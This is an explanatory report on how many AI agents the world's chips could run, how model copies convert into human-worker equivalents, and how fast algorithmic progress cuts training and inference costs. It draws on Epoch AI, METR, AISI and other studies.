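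Longer contexts also use up some of the gain in memory bandwidth. If the average context doubled every year and reading caches took up most of the bandwidth, a 4.1-fold increase in bandwidth each year would support only about twice as many agents. Larger models would reduce the number further.

Memory bandwidth doesn't improve with every new chip. GB200 and GB300 racks both read 576 TB a second, but the GB300 rack holds 20.7 TB, up from 13.4 TB in the GB200. Reading the full memory at peak bandwidth therefore takes 36 milliseconds on the GB300 rack and 23 on the GB200. Filling the extra space with active agents would slow each one from 43 to 28 tokens a second, so the space is more useful for the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool.

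### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI has used memory to estimate how many agents the world could soon run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. The calculation is

agents = number of GB300-equivalents that the memory allows × agents per GB300.

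An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Besides memory shipments, the estimate uses serving benchmarks and the cost of running an agent for an hour. Benchmarks can show directly how many copies of an open model a chip runs. For a closed model, cost can give a rough estimate. If an hour of an agent's work cost $2 in computing and a GB300 cost $4 an hour, the chip would be running two agents.

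If the chip sales described earlier keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add about 130 million H100e from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 51 million GB300s. The estimate for frontier models then implies between 0.6 and 3.3 agents per chip, and the estimate for V4-Pro implies 37. A frontier agent would need 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one running V4-Pro.

The number of agents per chip is much harder to estimate than memory shipments, because frontier developers don't publish their models' sizes or how many users share a chip. In the single-chip example, context length alone changed that number elevenfold, so a fivefold range for frontier models is fairly narrow.

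The estimate describes what the hardware could do if all of it ran agents. Li and Bye note that data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use, and developers will also need many of the chips for training and experiments. For their revenue estimate, they assume that 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers. Twenty percent of the frontier estimate is 7 to 34 million agents. These numbers are for today's best models, and larger successors would need more memory for each agent.

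Demand may not reach even this smaller number. Li and Bye calculate that at current prices, customers would have to pay $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year for that fifth of the compute. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. Unless demand grows faster than that, developers would have to lower their prices or find other uses for the chips.

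## How many human workers the copies amount to

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, enough for an average of 22 million copies running at 10 tokens a second. Converting this to a number of human workers requires a measure of one person's work. Analysts have used the brain's computing power, the speed of human thought, and the number of tokens a model uses to finish a task. For the same chips, these methods give estimates from about 100,000 to 80 million workers.

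### Three ways to convert copies into workers

A common estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, a brain does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours. Epoch AI estimated that the 480,000 H100e OpenAI used for inference could do around 10^25 FLOP a day, which is equivalent to

10^25 / (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers. It compares chips that run all day with brains that run all day, but a person works only about eight hours a day. Counting only those hours triples the unrounded result to about 350,000.

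The brain method assumes that a model needs as much calculation as a brain to do the same work. Nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s well, and if the true figure were 10^14 instead of 10^15, the chips would match ten times as many people. Even with an exact figure, we would know little about how efficient a model is. If GPT-5 has 120 billion active parameters, which is within Epoch AI's range, it needs only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write at the speed of human thought, a five-hundredth of the 10^15 figure for the brain.

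Researchers still use the method for distant forecasts, when nobody can know what the models will look like. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that process 10^24 FLOP/s in 2045. They could run 100 billion minds that each need 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1 billion that each need as much compute as a human brain.

Epoch AI's own estimate uses tokens. For the speed of human thought it took 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Then

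(19 × 10^12) / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

The 22 million copies amount to more than 22 million human workers, mainly because each copy runs 24 hours a day. Epoch AI assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. The result also depends on the human activity used for comparison. People type about 50 words a minute, and at that rate the same output would equal nearly 600 million workers. Epoch AI chose thinking because people think much more than they write or speak.

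The last method compares finished work. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each of METR's hour-long software tasks. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. This method avoids comparing a model's tokens with human thoughts, but it assumes that software tasks are representative of other work and that a working day equals eight separate one-hour tasks.

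| Yardstick | One worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 100,000 |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

### Epoch AI's combined estimate

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. It used both because the value of a GPT-5 token varies widely between tasks. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so it depends mostly on how GPT-5 writes software.

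Seven million workers is more than three times the 2.1 million employed by the world's largest employer. Epoch AI warns that the estimate doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. It covers only tasks the model could already perform.

More recent evidence supports the step from hours to days. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, across 211 software and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task eight times as long therefore needs about 4 to 8 times as many tokens, so Epoch AI's multiplication by eight is either about right or up to twice too high. The relationship may be steeper for very long tasks, since AISI also says that hour-long tasks take millions of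 tokens and week-long tasks take billions.

AISI's estimate of "millions" for an hour looks higher than Epoch AI's 100,000 to 1 million, but the two estimates may be based on different token counts. An operator can count all the text an agent sends back to the model at each step, only the part the chips have to process afresh, or only what the model writes. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a month of engineering work in which 99 percent of the tokens were input. The chips reused most of that input from the cache and computed only 6 percent of the total.

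The table applies those proportions to an hour-long task that takes 1 to 10 million tokens in total.

| Tokens counted | Tokens for an eight-hour day | Workers if OpenAI's 19 trillion is the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8 to 80 million | 0.24 to 2.4 million |
| Tokens computed afresh (6%) | 0.5 to 5 million | 4 to 40 million |
| Output only (1%) | 80,000 to 800,000 | 24 to 240 million |

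An analyst who divides one kind of token by another can therefore be wrong by a factor of up to 100. The middle row best suits an estimate that starts from FLOP, because cached tokens need little computation. It roughly agrees with Epoch AI's range, but the proportions come from a single project, and other agents will have different ones.

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests tracking whether AI systems stay within the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens per human workday of work done. Few companies publish data that would show this. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens per day, but those tokens helped people with their jobs, and nobody has reported how many hours of work they replaced.

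### Starting from the training cluster

To estimate how many copies of a future human-level AI could run at first, forecasters often start from the compute used to train it. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, its cluster must deliver 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table shows how many workers the cluster could run at once after training if utilisation stayed the same.

| Assumption about one worker | FLOP/s needed | Workers at once |
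|---|---|---|
| Needs as much as a human brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| Compute-optimal model at thinking speed | 2.8 × 10^14 | 80 million |
| Model with 120 billion active parameters at thinking speed | 2 × 10^12 | 11 billion |

The second row uses Nesov's ratio of 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives a model with 17 trillion active parameters. It ignores any shortage of training text. The third row assumes that human-level AI takes no more compute to run than GPT-5 may take. At a quarter of the training utilisation, which is more realistic for inference, all three numbers would be a quarter as large.

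One objection is that this method counts only the chips in a single training cluster, not the others a developer could rent. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn far more from a chip than most other customers, so it could outbid them. Renting is already normal. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

The objection is right about the total amount of AI labour, but it makes only a limited difference to one company. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting everything else would have multiplied its compute about ninefold. If all 16 million H100e operating then had run models as efficiently as OpenAI's inference chips, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would have risen to about 230 million.

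A developer might not get all those chips. Rivals with similar AI would bid for them too, and a government worried about theft might insist that the model run only on machines it controls. The training cluster is a reasonable basis for estimating what one developer could do in its first weeks with such a model, but the world's stock of compute is a better basis for estimating the effect on the whole economy.

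### A million fast copies in AI 2027

The summary of the AI 2027 forecast gives a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, 50 times human speed. The detailed table for the same quarter lists lower figures, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. These are copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model, running on about 1 million H100e.

The detailed figures are easier to reconcile with the hardware. They require

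600,000 × 430 × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s,

about half the 8-bit peak of a million H100e. That is high for inference, but the forecast assumes specialised chips. The summary's figures would need 2.7 × 10^21, a third more than the 8-bit peak, so they would work only with faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Six hundred thousand copies at 430 tokens a second write about 260 million tokens a second, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 220 million for OpenAI in 2025. By the thinking-speed method, the copies in the scenario would amount to 93 million workers, only slightly more than the 80 million for GPT-5. The scenario's dramatic consequences come from its assumption that each copy is superintelligent and fast, and have little to do with the volume of text.

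*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a less extreme assumption, that AI reaches expert level in AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. It estimates that a single leading developer's current compute could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands.

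### What "human-equivalent" leaves out

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, counts digital workers separately for each task. It divides the compute assigned to the task by the compute that one worker's output requires. Suppose a developer splits 10^25 FLOP a day equally between an easy task that needs 10^18 FLOP per worker per day and a hard one that needs 10^20. The developer gets 5 million workers on the easy task and 50,000 on the hard one. Given only the total of 5.05 million, a reader might assume that the workers can switch between tasks as people do, and couldn't tell how few are doing the hard one.

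If no model can do a task, the copies amount to zero workers on that task, however much compute is available. Such tasks still exist, including in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did much better on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

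In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Someone still has to find and supply what is missing from the models' work, so this score doesn't mean a copy is worth 65 percent of an employee.

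#### Failed attempts

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. A logistic curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 66 percent on hour-long tasks, so GPT-5 would need an average of 1.5 attempts per success. If failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, and Epoch AI's token counts don't already include them, the estimate of 7 million workers falls to about 4.6 million.

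On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed less often at longer tasks, completing an eight-hour one only about a quarter of the time. If the day's work were split into eight one-hour steps that each had to succeed on the first attempt, GPT-5 would complete all eight about 4 percent of the time. Retrying works only if a person or a test can tell which attempts failed.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily after that. A model that can do sixteen half-hour tasks may therefore still be far from able to do one eight-hour task, even though the total human time is the same.

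A developer can often raise the success rate by letting each copy use more tokens, but it can then run fewer copies. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the best models' 80 percent time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If agents used every token allowed under each limit, they would need 20 times the tokens for tasks that take people 7 times as long, so the same chips would do the work of about a third as many people.

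The gain from extra compute depends on the kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested models with larger token limits and repeated submissions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, and telling the model whether its answer was correct helped most on some coding and expert-knowledge questions. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI's explanation is that extra compute does little when an agent can't check its own work.

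#### Checking by people

People have to check the work that agents can't check themselves. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic's workforce, which found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. In interactive sessions, the agent spent 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to answer. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent workdays for every eight-hour human shift that month, and that the typical researcher ran four agents at once.

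At Anthropic's ratio, 22 million copies working around the clock would need about 11 million people to direct them full time. Fewer people would be needed if agents required less supervision, and the number of agents each person directs has probably been rising as models improve. But even at companies that build the models and have easy access to chips, a person currently keeps only a handful of agents busy, so the number of copies the hardware could run is a poor guide to how much work gets done.

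#### Speed and continuous work

Agents also work at a different speed from people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that on tasks both completed successfully, agents took 88 percent less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The comparison favours the agents because it leaves out every task they failed.

Speed also allows work that extra copies can't do. At 50 times human speed, a copy does a year of thinking in about a week. This matters for a proof or a program where each step depends on the one before. Slower copies are better for work that divides easily, such as answering millions of customers. Speed helps much less when the copies have to wait for an experiment or a training run.

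Software can also work nights and weekends. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops works the hours of 4.2 people. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their estimate of 33 to 171 million agents, which is based on memory shipments, into the hours of 140 to 700 million employees. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million already includes most of this effect because it compares a full day of tokens with an eight-hour shift. Multiplying it by three for continuous work would count the same hours twice.

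### What a yearly tripling makes up for

Many of these uncertainties are constant factors. If the true number of workers is a tenth of the estimate, it is still a tenth after compute triples, so the developer reaches any given number about two years later than expected. The table gives the delay for several possible errors, assuming the number of workers triples each year.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible error | Delay at 3 times a year |
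|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at hour-long tasks | 1.5-fold | 4 months |
| OpenAI's total compute (0.8 to 1.4 million H100e) | 1.75-fold | 6 months |
| Eight-hour or 24-hour working day | 3-fold | 1 year |
| Tokens per hour-long task | 10-fold | 2.1 years |
| Brain method or Epoch AI's median | 60-fold | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI's full interval | 750-fold | 6 years |

The first three hardly matter for a forecast several years ahead. The last two still do, because six years is longer than the recent trend has lasted. If capacity to run agents kept growing at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Li estimated for the year to mid-2026, the delays would be shorter, and a tenfold error would mean a delay of 18 months. For a developer that always ran its newest compute-optimal model, the same error would mean a delay of more than four years, because the number of copies would grow only 1.7-fold a year.

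More compute doesn't make up so easily for an error that grows over time, such as a yearly rise in the tokens that agents need for a day's work. It also doesn't directly help with tasks that models can't do, since three times as many copies would still do none of that work. Larger training runs and better algorithms may make those tasks possible, but we can't tell when from the number of chips running copies.

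The number of people available to direct and check the copies' work doesn't triple each year. If each person could supervise only a fixed number of copies, a developer would soon have more than its staff could supervise, and the extra chips would be more useful for training or experiments. Even without that limit, tripling the number of copies doing research may not triple the amount of research they produce.

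## How algorithmic progress makes the same compute do more

Developers can also get more out of the chips they already have by improving their methods. Most measurements of this algorithmic progress include better training data, so Anson Ho calls it "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. Suppose that training a model to a certain test score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^24 now, an efficiency gain of 3. A developer that still uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP then has 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute relative to last year, and gets a model that would have needed three times as much compute with last year's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to having a larger fleet of hardware.

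Separately, algorithmic progress can reduce the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" for inference to mean the compute that runs AI researchers multiplied by the research output per unit of compute. A threefold gain in training efficiency lets a developer reproduce last year's model with a third of the training compute, while the same gain in inference efficiency lets it run three times as many copies at last year's level with the same compute.

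Training efficiency improves mainly through better model designs and better data. The transformer has been the dominant design for language models since its introduction in 2017. Given a large amount of compute, it learns more than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Models also learn more from each token when the training text is better filtered.

Inference takes less compute when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Sparse models and lower-precision arithmetic, both described earlier, also let the same chips generate more tokens.

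Better training methods usually also reduce the compute needed to run a model. If a developer needs a third of the training compute to reach a given level of performance and splits the saving evenly between parameters and data, the model has √3 ≈ 1.7 times fewer parameters, and the same chips can run about 1.7 times as many copies. Any further increase in copies has to come from methods such as distillation.

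Distillation can make training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, but it learned by imitating BERT, which had to be trained first. A company that is behind can use distillation to catch up with less compute, but the leader has no better model to imitate. Estimates that count only the small model's compute therefore overstate how much compute the leader can save.

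### The 2024 estimate for training

The most direct way to measure training efficiency is to train old and new designs until they reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute with 2019 methods than with 2012 methods, a gain of about 1.7 times a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead estimated the gain for language models from published results. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, amount of training data and publication date were known, along with their scores at predicting standard test texts. They started from the scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla:

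L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are its numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and had trained on more text. They then fitted these factors to the data.

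Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply. If progress doubles effective parameters in a time T_N and effective data in a time T_D, it doubles effective compute in a time T, where

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

For example, doubling times of 24 months for parameters and 12 months for data would give 8 months for compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated T at 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. In yearly terms, the interval is 1.8 to 6.3 times, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of their equation. The ten that predicted best gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

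If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient. The physical compute in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed more to the improvement in models. A separate breakdown also attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to larger models and datasets. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain in their data.

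A more basic problem is that researchers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good on a given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Newer estimates for training

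Later studies have mostly measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. A single benchmark is a poor basis for long trends because models soon reach the top scores, so Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability score, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark gets a difficulty score and a slope that describes how quickly models go from failing it to mastering it. The researchers estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell 6-fold a year.

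Ho's survey also lists two other studies from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 (recalculated with newer data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 | 2–200 (around a best guess of 20) |

Several of these estimates come from choosing a capability level and tracking the least compute that any model used to reach it. Each level often has only a few models, so one pair can produce an absurd trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

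Comparing models released further apart gives more believable results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with the same compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from comparisons like this.

Ho's best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most of the estimates partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the studies capture poorly. But at that rate, the gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million-fold. Ho finds this hard to explain by changes in model design alone, since the two models are fairly similar.

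*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that progress shared by all developers played a much smaller role. Over the period studied, the compute behind frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Developers also differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Yet the compute needed to reach modest capability levels fell by up to 8,000-fold. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on those levels can therefore be far too high for a developer at the frontier.

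### Gains that depend on the scale of training

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the inventions overlap.

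They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. Training on more data relative to model size, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the other improvements they counted added 2.6, for a total of

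352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

With only 10^16 FLOP, the total might be just 20. Better algorithms have therefore helped large developers far more than small ones.

Efficiency can also appear to improve without any new invention, because some designs save more compute at larger scales. Suppose a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^24 FLOP, 8 at 10^25 and 16 at 10^26. A developer that starts at 10^24 FLOP and makes its runs ten times larger each year will see the efficiency gain double each year. The gain will stay at a factor of 4 if its runs don't grow.

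The measured rate depends on the old design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. It grew by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stayed at twice that of transformers that use all their parameters. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 percent rate would overestimate the improvement over today's models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the argument. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Capability grows in proportion to A until A equals T, then stops growing at T^2. With 100 units of compute, better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000, after which the developer needs more compute to benefit from further improvements in algorithms.

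Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a hard limit. The evidence for scale-dependence also comes from very small models. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold estimate extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in the exponent would change the estimate about threefold.

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 is about a seventh of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues calculated. They describe this as growth of 2.1 times a year instead of 2.8. But they spread their total over the eleven years from 2012, while the 22,000 covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, the totals correspond to 2.5 and 3.0 times a year, a small difference for estimates this uncertain.

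If most of the gain depends on scale, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. But Ho points out that models improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gain depends on scale. Better data is a more likely cause.

### How much comes from data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the contribution of data by combining old and new training methods with old and new text. The methods ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to those of OLMo-2, an open model, in 2025. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators used a trained classifier to select useful text. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

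At the largest size, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, much less than the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, which is true of benchmark scores, where the gains roughly add, but not of compute savings.

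Their yearly rate is about half the 2024 estimate. They suggest their models were too small to benefit from some inventions, and they didn't test newer kinds of data, such as text written by other models. Many model improvements also have benefits this experiment couldn't measure, such as keeping a very large training run stable. But data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text.

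Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most of the gain to data, but sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Examples include DeepSeek's compressed attention, a new training method called Muon and the success of reinforcement learning. The success of reinforcement learning still depended partly on data, because a model must already be able to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

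### What it costs to run a model at a given level

Outsiders can track inference efficiency more easily because companies publish their prices. But prices can also fall because hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink, and neither reduces the number of operations a task takes.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by its price per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

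| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The usual summary is that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of competition and hardware. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Comparing the first two rows suggests that competition and other commercial factors lowered prices by a further factor of 1.2 a year for science questions and 2.5 for mathematics.

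The hardware adjustment contains a small error. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that computing costs fall 30 percent a year, but the study they cite found a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. Correcting this raises the last row to about 3.5 and 3.6. Using the 49 percent improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 lowers it to 3.1 for both benchmarks, so "about 3" remains a reasonable estimate either way.

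The 90 percent intervals are wide, roughly 1.4 to 8 for the adjusted mathematics figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but there were so few models that the data are consistent with no fall. The result also depends on including only the best offers. Among all open models, the cost of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone would produce.

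*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts this threefold estimate for inference and attributes most of the gain to distillation. It argues that the gain does not confirm the threefold gain in training, because the two numbers describe different things.

#### Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold reduction in a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08). Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

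The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The rate of decline is about 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a level can charge a high price until others catch up. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

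Roodman's rate is higher than most of those in *The Price of Progress*, but it covers a longer period, different benchmarks and models released in 2026. The two studies' rates are closer for mathematics, where the older rate is 11.7, with an interval of 5 to 26. The 13-fold fall also includes cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. Dividing out the 49 percent yearly improvement in hardware leaves about 9, which still includes changes in margins. The figure of about 3 is therefore a better starting point than 13 for estimating how many more copies the same chips can run.

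*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu estimated from 21,024 posted prices that the price per token of a model of given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or by a factor of e^0.73 ≈ 2.1. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Zhu's data cover offers across the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest one at each level, which probably explains part of the gap. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed Zhu's yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the estimated decline.

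These disagreements greatly affect forecasts. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more chips or human researchers. They did so in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

#### The older range of 9 to 900 times

Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports an older and much wider range, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The range spans separate trends for different levels of performance on six benchmarks, not uncertainty about one number. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

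Most of these rates overstate how fast the cost of a task falls, because they track the price per token. If the price per token falls 50-fold but the new model uses ten times as many tokens, the cost per question falls only fivefold. *The Price of Progress* counts tokens and includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark. It also leaves out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because commercial language models were new.

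The fastest trends in the older study came from its last year, so they covered only a short time. Roodman found that prices fall fastest at first, which suggests that those trends wouldn't have lasted.

The choice of statistical method can produce almost as wide a range from a single benchmark. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted the same programming data in three ways and got halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. Over a year, costs would fall by factors of about 31, 365 and 3,200, respectively. The methods differ in whether they treat scatter around the fitted line as variation in cost, in time or in both, which greatly affects the result when the points are widely scattered.

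### Longer thinking and the cost of each use

The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance can fall even as the cost of running the best model rises. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of getting the highest available score on its benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were larger and produced longer reasoning.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist. He says reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so a developer has to pay for more inference to benefit from it. Training costs can be spread over many users, but inference costs recur with each task. A $1 billion training run costs $1 per task over a billion tasks and 10 cents per task over ten billion. If each task also needs $2 of inference, that cost stays at $2 per task however many tasks the model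 does.

Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning takes far more compute than inference to produce the same improvement in performance. In OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics test, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The second improvement is about half as large, so matching the first would take two hundredfold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times as much. Ord found broadly similar results for o3 and GPT-5.

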